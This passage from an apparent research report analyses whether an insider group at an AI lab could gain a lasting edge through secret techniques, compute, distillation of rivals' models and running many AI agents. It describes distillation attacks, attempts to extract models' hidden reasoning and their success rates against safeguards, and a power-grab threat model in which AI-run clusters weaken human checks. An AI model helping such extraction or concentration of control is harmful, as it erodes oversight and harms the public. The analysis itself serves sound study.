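The current version of the paper gives smaller totals that follow the same pattern. It puts the gain over an LSTM at 3,360x for the compute that notable models used in 2023, and at perhaps 20x for $10^{16}$ operations. The larger figure extrapolates from tiny models to ones that used many thousands of times more compute. If the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The researchers also concede that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as carefully as Transformers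 have been.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts seven well-known techniques by whether their main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. The University of Chicago team, which includes Josephson, took most of its estimates of the gains from the papers that introduced the techniques.

| Technique | What it does | Estimated gain | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
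| Transformer | Processes all tokens together | 20–50x | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | 7–11x | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | 4.8–7x | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model writes an answer | None in training, but up to 12x faster writing | Yes |
| Rotary position embeddings | Tell the model how far apart tokens are | 1.7x | No |
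| Layer normalization | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.67x | No |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data between parts of a chip's memory | None by this measure, but 2–4x faster | No |

All of the large gains come from scale-dependent techniques. If the same is true of secret techniques, a small rival would be least able to make good use of the ones most worth stealing.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested five of these techniques on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Sparse attention and multi-query attention reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.52x and 0.67x of the baseline. In the larger model, both figures rose to just under 1x. Layer normalization and rotary embeddings improved efficiency at both sizes.

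These experiments are weak evidence of scale-dependence. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither scale-dependent technique showed a gain above 1x at either size. Multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model faster to run, which a test of training efficiency doesn't measure. The larger model ended with a lower error with sparse attention than without it, which by the paper's own definition should mean a gain above 1x, but the reported gain is 0.96x. The gains from the supposedly scale-independent techniques also changed with scale. Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention gave the combined 3.5x gain that Josephson reported in the smaller model, but 1.8x in the larger one.

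The MIT experiments are better evidence, because they cover a much wider range of compute and compare whole curves. But they concern the Transformer, a technique from 2017, and measure how well a model predicts text, while an insider group's most valuable secrets may well be in post-training. Forethought says that nobody has made a similar measurement of how the gain from reinforcement learning grows with compute. It expects some growth because a model must solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the successful attempts, and because small models level off well below large ones. Forethought thinks the gain is likely to depend on scale but calls the question "deeply uncertain".

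An experiment to settle this would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, so its results also depend on the data and the pretraining. Its main value is probably in helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning compare recipes on one kind of problem, so they don't show how much more a frontier lab would gain than a small one.

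The gain from mixture of experts may depend more on scale than the MIT paper assumes. The paper counts it as a constant 2x, but Forethought cites two studies in which it keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7x at $10^{22}$ operations in one study and 20x at only $10^{20}$ in the other.

Scale-dependence also affects how long a technique stays secret. A small lab testing an idea might see no benefit and drop it, even if it would give a 50x gain at the frontier. A peer lab running large experiments would see a big improvement. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so nobody with that much compute could have overlooked the idea for long. An insider group could therefore have the most trouble hiding its best techniques from its closest rivals. It could hide them more easily from small labs, but those labs couldn't make full use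 of them.

Smaller labs may still be able to find such techniques. The experiments behind the original Transformer were tiny by current standards. Researchers can also test an idea on several small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. Outsiders can't easily judge how well that works for the techniques labs now keep secret.

### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the question from the other end. They collected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and asked how much of the difference between models came from compute and how much from technique. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Their equation was:

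$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79 \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

Here $y$ is a model's score after correction for guessing, and $C$ is its training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times more compute multiplies those odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers shared. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute, and the last term is the variation among models that the other terms don't explain.

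A term converts to a multiple of compute as 10^(term/0.79). The period term for the most recent models is 0.69, so shared progress between the first and last thirds of the data was equivalent to about 7.5 times as much compute. Microsoft and Nvidia had the largest developer terms, and both used compute about 60 times as efficiently as the small developers that served as the baseline. DeepSeek, despite its reputation for efficiency, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline.

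The 60x advantage does not measure secret techniques alone, because Mertens and colleagues also include good datasets, engineering skill and help from stronger "teacher" models in the developer term. Companies that concentrate on small models may also get higher values, though the evidence for this is weak. A company's efficiency also varied greatly from one model to the next. After accounting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company that had mastered a secret recipe would presumably get more consistent results, unless it was aiming its models at different uses.

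Compute mattered most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Moving from Meta to OpenAI | +0.3 |
| Features of the two models | −1.3 |

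They attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to it.

This result depends partly on a doubtful number. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at $10^{27.6}$ operations, about 5,000 times Llama 2's. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for large closed models like this one. Josh You's estimate for a run a quarter as large implies that $10^{27.6}$ operations would have taken at least 800,000 chips, probably for about three months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of only 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024, shortly before GPT-4.5 came out.

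An overestimate would also help explain the −1.3 in the table, which means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than its compute predicted. If OpenAI used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute's contribution would drop to about 2.1 and the −1.3 would shrink to about −0.5. Compute would still be the largest contributor by far. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and compute still accounted for most of the progress at the frontier.

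The study is much less informative about the labs that matter most to an insider group. OpenAI's developer term is worth about 10x in compute, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.2x to several hundred x. Anthropic's and xAI's terms are just as imprecise, so the data can't show whether any of these labs had better techniques than the others. The study also excludes reasoning models, the biggest technical jump of the period, and ends before labs greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning.

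The 80–90% figure also describes a period in which frontier compute grew enormously, so compute was bound to explain a lot. If two labs have the same number of chips, technique explains all of the difference between them. The study is therefore good evidence that MiniMax can't overtake OpenAI with clever methods alone, but it doesn't show that a secret would be worth little to a group competing with Google.

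### How long a compute-bound ability stays exclusive

A lead in compute protects any particular ability only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If a rival has $1/G$ of the compute that the leader used, and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the rival can reach that ability after this many months:

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

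The usual estimate of $r$ is about 3x a year, and the highest, MIRI's, is 60x. For modest abilities, data from Mertens and colleagues suggest a rate faster than 3x. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold after January 2023. The data end in March 2025, so the decline was at least about 6x a year.

| Rival's compute | At 3x a year | At 6x a year | At 60x a year |
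|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the leader's | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| A third | 12 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 50 months | 31 months | 13 months |

These times assume that the rival buys no more chips. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 13 months instead of 25 if it tripled its compute every year, roughly as the world did in 2025.

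Scale-dependence, by contrast, could make a compute gap last longer. At a fixed $10^{18}$ operations, a 155x improvement over eight years is only about 1.9x a year, a rate at which a tenfold gap would last almost four years. A serious rival has far more compute than that, so its rate is probably higher. But it may still be lower than the usual 3x a year, which comes mostly from developers whose compute was growing quickly.

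The rate also depends on where the rival starts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. A rival that already has all the modern methods can't count on the historical rate continuing, since much of that rate reflects gains it has already had.

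Open-weight models nevertheless trail the closed frontier by only about four to seven months. For a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to stay even seven months behind, the compute needed for a given ability would have to fall about 50-fold a year. If the developer's own compute tripled every year, the compute needed would still have to fall about 17-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 3x or 6x. The compute gap between open developers and the leaders may be smaller for final training runs than for total budgets, or open developers may get a great deal of help from the outputs of the leaders' models.

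Even after a smaller rival develops the same capability, the leader can run more copies of its model. A group that needs a million AI workers therefore keeps its advantage as long as rivals have too few chips to run that many.

### Who has enough compute to match a leader

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column applies the formula above at 3x a year, assuming each lab puts the same share of its chips into the project.

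| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | OpenAI's lead | Time to match OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.1x | 1 month |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.5x | 4 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.7x | 6 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2.8x | 11 months |

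Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, since the ranges overlap. The other four labs together had about two and a half times as much as OpenAI. None of the five had close to a tenfold lead over its nearest competitor, so a group at any of them could not rely on total compute alone to keep an ability from the others for long.

A lab could still get further ahead on one project by stopping most of its other work, which normally uses most of its compute. It could then put several times more compute into a single run than a peer of the same size normally would, though the peer could do the same once it noticed.

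The five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10–15% of them. The compute the five labs didn't use served smaller developers, open models, and applications such as video generation, biology and social media recommendations.

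Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mostly from these companies. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and used roughly half of its share for its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and companies using Gemini models. If Google learned a rival's technique and thought it important enough, it could give DeepMind far more chips than OpenAI has, although it would have to disappoint many of those customers.

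A lab can also gain compute quickly by renting it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to \$15 billion a year. The rented capacity was about a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. A contract like this could close a 1.5x gap much sooner than better techniques would.

The leading developers' share of compute may grow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the world as a whole. If the two had 20% of the world's compute between them and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration. Such growth would leave small developers much further behind, but the two companies would still face competition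 from each other.

Governments' access to compute is harder to estimate. The five largest owners are all American, so the US government is the one best able to gather enough chips to match a leading lab, by buying capacity or by compelling companies to provide it. China's chips are part of the remaining 29%, along with those of xAI and smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese labs, but Liang's trouble getting even a tenth of the chips he wanted suggests that DeepSeek, at least, is far behind. A Chinese state project that pooled several companies' chips could be much closer.

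## Whether rivals can copy a model from its outputs

A rival that can query the leader's best model can train its own model on the answers. Those answers depend on both the leader's chips and its techniques, so the rival gets some of the benefit of both without having either. Selling access to the model could therefore shrink a compute lead that would survive the publication of every recipe in the lab.

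### How distillation works

The rival sends many prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then fine-tunes its own model, called the student, to make it more likely to write the same answers.

Researchers originally used "distillation" for a narrower method. According to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, the student in that method learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access don't reveal enough to make this possible. Rivals therefore have to learn from the text alone.

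The most useful text includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the steps it writes out before answering, because the student can then learn those steps as well as the answer. Many American developers therefore hide the traces and show customers a summary at most.

A rival can also use the teacher to help train its own model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data or to grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A good grader is valuable for tasks that simple software can't check, such as converting a large program to another programming language without breaking its features. Because the teacher runs on its owner's chips, the rival can use more of its own chips for other work.

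### DeepSeek-R1 and its Qwen students

In early 2025, DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs, and published the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table gives scores that Epoch AI collected on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
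|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten percentage points of R1 on every test, and the training took little compute. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough. One pass through that much text with the 32-billion-weight student takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly a five-thousandth of R1's estimated training compute. The estimate leaves out the compute for generating the text with R1 and for pretraining Qwen, which Alibaba had already done.

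DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher. The distilled model did significantly better on every test. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a small model relying on reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still fall short of a distilled one. But they thought that advancing beyond human intelligence might require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

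Such scores are hard to turn into a general saving in compute. Epoch AI finds that distilling R1 gave a severalfold saving in pretraining compute on GPQA, but at least a hundredfold saving on MATH. Because these results differ so much, neither benchmark is a good guide to a model's overall abilities.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which is not enough to close a tenfold compute gap, but its evidence is rather thin. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, and people who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though some other tests show a larger difference.

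### What the student doesn't get

The smallest Qwen student got less than half of R1's score on GPQA and little more than a third of its score on AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests.

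A more serious limit is that a rival trying to reach the frontier still has to do its own reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled text mostly gives the student a starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards, when the student learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they don't show what the student would do. Beren, who distils models at the AI company Zyphra, says the hard parts are building varied environments and checkers that a model can't cheat. He points out that DeepSeek had already trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without starting from any teacher's traces.

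Lambert agrees that distillation now contributes less than it did, because reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Lambert expects it to help most when a developer enters a field where others are far ahead, such as advanced physics (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Even then, the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Teams building open training sets have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model has worked better.

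CNAS thinks distillation matters much more than this. It argues that a student model that starts out stronger can solve more of the practice problems in reinforcement learning, and so learns more from them. A modest gain from fine-tuning could therefore grow later in training. It also argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile.

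The argument about effort shows that distillation is worth what companies put into it, which may be little. Beren says developers prefer it to hiring human experts because it is far cheaper and gives much of the same quality. A company could therefore use distillation heavily without depending on it. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the effect directly would mean training a model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that nobody outside the companies has the materials to do so.

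Tests of finished models don't settle the question either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American government testing centres. On a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The headline suggests distillation may explain the gap, since a model trained on another's outputs might learn the easier parts of a skill and miss the hardest. But a developer with too few chips for long reinforcement learning runs could get the same scores without copying anyone.

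### The disputed campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

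These figures and names come from Anthropic. The company says it identified the developers from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, was careful to describe the exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret the figures, because it supports export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on copying and that copying at this scale requires advanced chips.

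Lambert guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would have given MiniMax and Moonshot a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. His team's fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion, so he thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

OpenAI made its own accusation on September 30. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, beginning in early July, to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said a core group of these users were people associated with Moonshot, but that it wasn't clear whether everyone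 involved was working together. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the Moonshot link.

OpenAI also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Even if all 16,000 had, and each had yielded 25,000 tokens, Lambert's upper figure, the total would have been 400 million tokens, a tenth of what it takes to distil R1. The two-day burst therefore looks more like a trial than an effort to collect a complete training set, though OpenAI may have missed other attempts.

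Moonshot had denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The denial doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's claim, since people at Moonshot could have tried to extract reasoning without using it in that model. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5, at least, probably came out too late for Moonshot to have distilled it into Kimi K3.

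Some independent evidence comes from a study by researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations, described in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* The researchers gave open models the opening words of reasoning traces from closed ones and compared what followed. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American open model didn't show this resemblance to Claude. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Some of Kimi K3's resemblance could have come from AI-written text on the internet, although this explanation is less natural because the companies had kept the original traces hidden.

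The US government has sided with the companies. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. That claim is much stronger than Lambert or Beren would accept. In an earlier White House memo, though, the president's science adviser said that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

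American companies, like Chinese ones, distil their competitors' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, he remarked that AI companies generally distil each other, then answered "Partly". An admission in court is better evidence than a competitor's accusation, and xAI is one of the five American developers with the most compute. An insider group therefore has to expect peer labs to distil its own lab's model wherever that model is ahead of theirs.

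### How much hidden reasoning protects

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, examines how much a rival gains from seeing a teacher model's exact reasoning. It describes training student models, all starting from the same pretrained model, on the teacher's work. Some were trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the others on what an ordinary user sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and a record of the tools the teacher used.

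The tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually performed better. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most compute tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and the compute was for inference.

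This result fits Beren's view that reinforcement learning makes the starting material less important. But the remaining advantage appeared with heavy use of inference, which a serious attacker would probably accept to break into a well-defended network. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit how much hacking ability a student acquires. The study is OpenAI's own. It compares two ways of distilling a model, so it doesn't show how much worse either student would have done without a teacher.

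Rivals may also be able to partly make up for not having the reasoning traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that student models learned more from artificial reasoning, reconstructed from a teacher model's visible output, than from the answers and summaries alone.

OpenAI has made its models' reasoning traces much harder to extract, by its own measurements. In its tests, automated attackers trying to recover a model's reasoning about an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, OKDiario reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

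If these rates held for every attempt, a rival using the more successful kind of attack would once have needed about two attempts per trace and would now need about 110. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Collecting that many traces would now take about 110 million attempts, roughly seven times the exchanges Anthropic counted in all three campaigns, and would give OpenAI far more chances to notice a pattern. The calculation doesn't cover methods OpenAI didn't test. Outside researchers had found working attacks on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only months earlier, and the companies blocked those attacks after the researchers reported them.

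A lab can also make its visible reasoning less useful to copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes a way to choose a model's words so that its answers stay fairly accurate but student models trained on its reasoning learn less. In one test, the method lowered a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. The speaker presenting the paper expected that a rival could get around the method by filtering the text.

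### What a withheld model keeps from rivals

Refusing to let rivals use the model is a more complete defence than any of these. If nobody outside the lab can query it, rivals have no answers to train on, so secrecy protects the model itself as well as the recipe behind it. A group whose advantage comes from compute therefore also has a reason to keep its model secret, even if it wouldn't mind rivals reading the recipe.

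Distillation could help smaller rivals catch up much sooner. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by 3x a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 25 months to reach that ability. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four, which is within Epoch AI's guess, the wait falls to 10 months. For a rival that also triples its own compute every year, distillation shortens the wait from 13 months to 5.

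Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and five months falls within that range. This match could be a coincidence, since the factor of four is only a guess. But if distillation does explain the short lag, withholding the best models would more than double it.

*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnected, argues instead that losing access to the best American models would be a temporary setback. Independent labs that have come to rely on distillation would suffer most. Large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi would suffer less because they have plenty of their own data, and a domestic industry could supply the rest. Withholding a model would hinder a peer lab even less if it were already training something similar, as OpenAI was when it matched Claude Mythos Preview without access to it.

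In February 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that no leading lab would soon risk ending sales of API access, which lets customers' software query its models. Six weeks later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release while still selling other models. A lab that withholds a model gives up revenue, so it may prefer to release part of what the model can do.

Restricting access to some of a model's abilities only partly protects them from being copied. OpenAI limits who can use GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that its safeguards may interrupt even legitimate work. But OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defence could learn skills that also apply to attacks. A rival might therefore acquire some of the restricted ability without asking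 Astra to hack anything.

Rivals can indirectly copy a model even if the lab never releases it. Lambert says that frontier labs use internal-only models to generate training data for other models. If a lab sells access to one of those other models, rivals can distil it by training on its outputs, and so pick up what it learned from the secret model. An insider group could prevent this only by stopping colleagues from using the secret model to generate training data. That is one of its most valuable uses, so the colleagues would probably notice.

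The secret model's saved answers are also much easier to take than its weights. At about four bytes per token, the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would fill roughly 16 gigabytes, about a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3's files. One successful copy could be enough to spread the ability widely. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can freely distil from that developer's model.

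## Whether a small group inside a lab can command enough compute

An insider group that keeps a model away from rivals still needs chips to run it. Those chips belong to the lab or to a cloud company the lab rents from, and the lab's other staff and its customers use them too. How much compute the group can take depends on its goal and on whether it includes the chief executive.

### Training a new model

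Pretraining a frontier model in private would be very hard. Josh You estimates that a run of the size once expected for GPT-5 would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. A chief executive can order a run like that, but the staff who manage the cluster have to set it up, and researchers on other projects lose their chips. If the lab has to rent more capacity, the cloud provider and whoever approves the spending, probably including the board, also hear about it. A handful of researchers can't order such a run or rent the extra capacity without the executives.

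The final run is also only about a tenth of the cost, based on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the money. A group that the lab knows about inherits the results of those experiments, but a group hiding a technique from its colleagues has to run its own. Those may take little compute at first, since about half of the published innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100 chips. But to test the technique at frontier scale, the group would need a large run that its colleagues would see.

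Changing an existing model can take far less compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 chips for about four days. Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run of that size would use less than a thousandth of its chips. Forethought notes that technical staff often fine-tune models in their ordinary research, and that any such run could produce a model that no longer follows the lab's rules. A few researchers could therefore do this without asking for an unusual amount of compute. But a run that small would improve a model far less than the full-size reinforcement learning a frontier model gets.

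A chief executive may not need a private training run, because the lab will train its next model anyway, openly and for commercial reasons, with hundreds of people helping. The executive's group then only has to control who uses the finished model and how many chips run it.

### Running many copies or a few

A small group can easily pay to run the few copies of a model needed for one break-in or one small research project. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in an AI-safety research project, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents took 800 hours of computing and about \$18,000. A successful attack on AISI's hardest simulated network cost \$168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Getting access to the model without its safeguards is harder, because most researchers can't demand it as a chief executive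 can.

Running thousands of copies requires a significant share of the lab's chips. The research project cost about \$22.50 an hour per agent. At that price, running 300 agents around the clock would cost \$59 million a year. The lab's own costs may be quite different, but the estimate helps show who could spend that much. A chief executive could probably find the money in a research budget of several billion dollars, but if a few researchers spent it, a manager would soon ask what it was for.

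| What the group wants | Rough scale | A chief executive | A few researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pretrain a frontier model | Half of a lab's chips for three months | Needs cluster staff, researchers, money and perhaps a new cloud contract | Can't do it alone |
| To fine-tune an existing model | From about 1,000 chips for four days | Needs a few technical people | Could use their normal share of chips |
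| To run thousands of copies | Tens of millions of dollars a year or more | Has to take chips from other teams or from customers | Couldn't keep it up for long |
| To run a few copies | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Has no difficulty | Need access to the model more than compute |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a cloud provider could in principle cut a group off. It has little reason to do so while the group stays within the capacity the lab already rents, because a provider can measure how busy its chips are much more easily than it can tell what they are being used for. A group that wants more capacity needs a new contract, and the provider may be a competitor, as xAI is for Anthropic.

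A government could demand access to a lab's model for itself. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the US government had approved, which suggests that labs will cooperate. A government could also shut down a data centre, which is too big to hide and uses an enormous amount of electricity. A chief executive acting against the government would therefore have much less secure control of the chips than one acting with it.

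On AXRP, Davidson said that leaders who grab power today rely on many other people, so they need justifications their supporters can rally behind. On a smaller scale, even a chief executive who takes chips from a product team has to give people reasons. This check would weaken if AI systems ran the cluster and did the research, because fewer people would be in a position to object.

### Three hundred agents against thirty thousand

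In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A group with 1% of that capacity could run 300. Suppose that a peer lab runs 30,000 agents of the same quality, and that total output is simply the number of agents multiplied by what each one gets done:

$$300 \times 100 = 30{,}000 \times 1$$

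The group would need a technique that made its agents 100 times as productive for the same compute. That gain equals two 10x jumps like the one from reasoning models, or more than four years of ordinary progress. The group would also have to hide the technique from both its own lab and rivals. If the technique got out, the peer lab's agents would become 100 times as productive too, and the group would be back at 1% of that lab's output.

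The secret would also have to reduce the compute needed to run the model. Suppose it instead reduced the *training* compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 100. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best size for a model grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. The group could therefore get the same ability from a model about a tenth the size, which would need about a tenth as much compute to run. The group could then run 3,000 agents, still only a tenth of the peer lab's number.

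This arithmetic overstates the benefit of adding agents by treating them as interchangeable. Thirty thousand agents do less than 100 times as much useful research as 300, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for experiments and people. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If people must do 5% of the work, even unlimited agents can't make it go more than 20 times faster.

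Researchers disagree about how quickly the returns diminish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that AI progress would double if everyone at a lab worked about five times faster. It puts the figure implied by another forecasting group's model at around eight times. Anthropic's own statement implied about 40 times, which Redwood finds hard to believe. If progress $P$ follows a simple power of the speed of work $S$, these estimates translate as follows:

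$$P = S^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 5} \approx 0.43, \quad \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 8} \approx 0.33, \quad \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19$$

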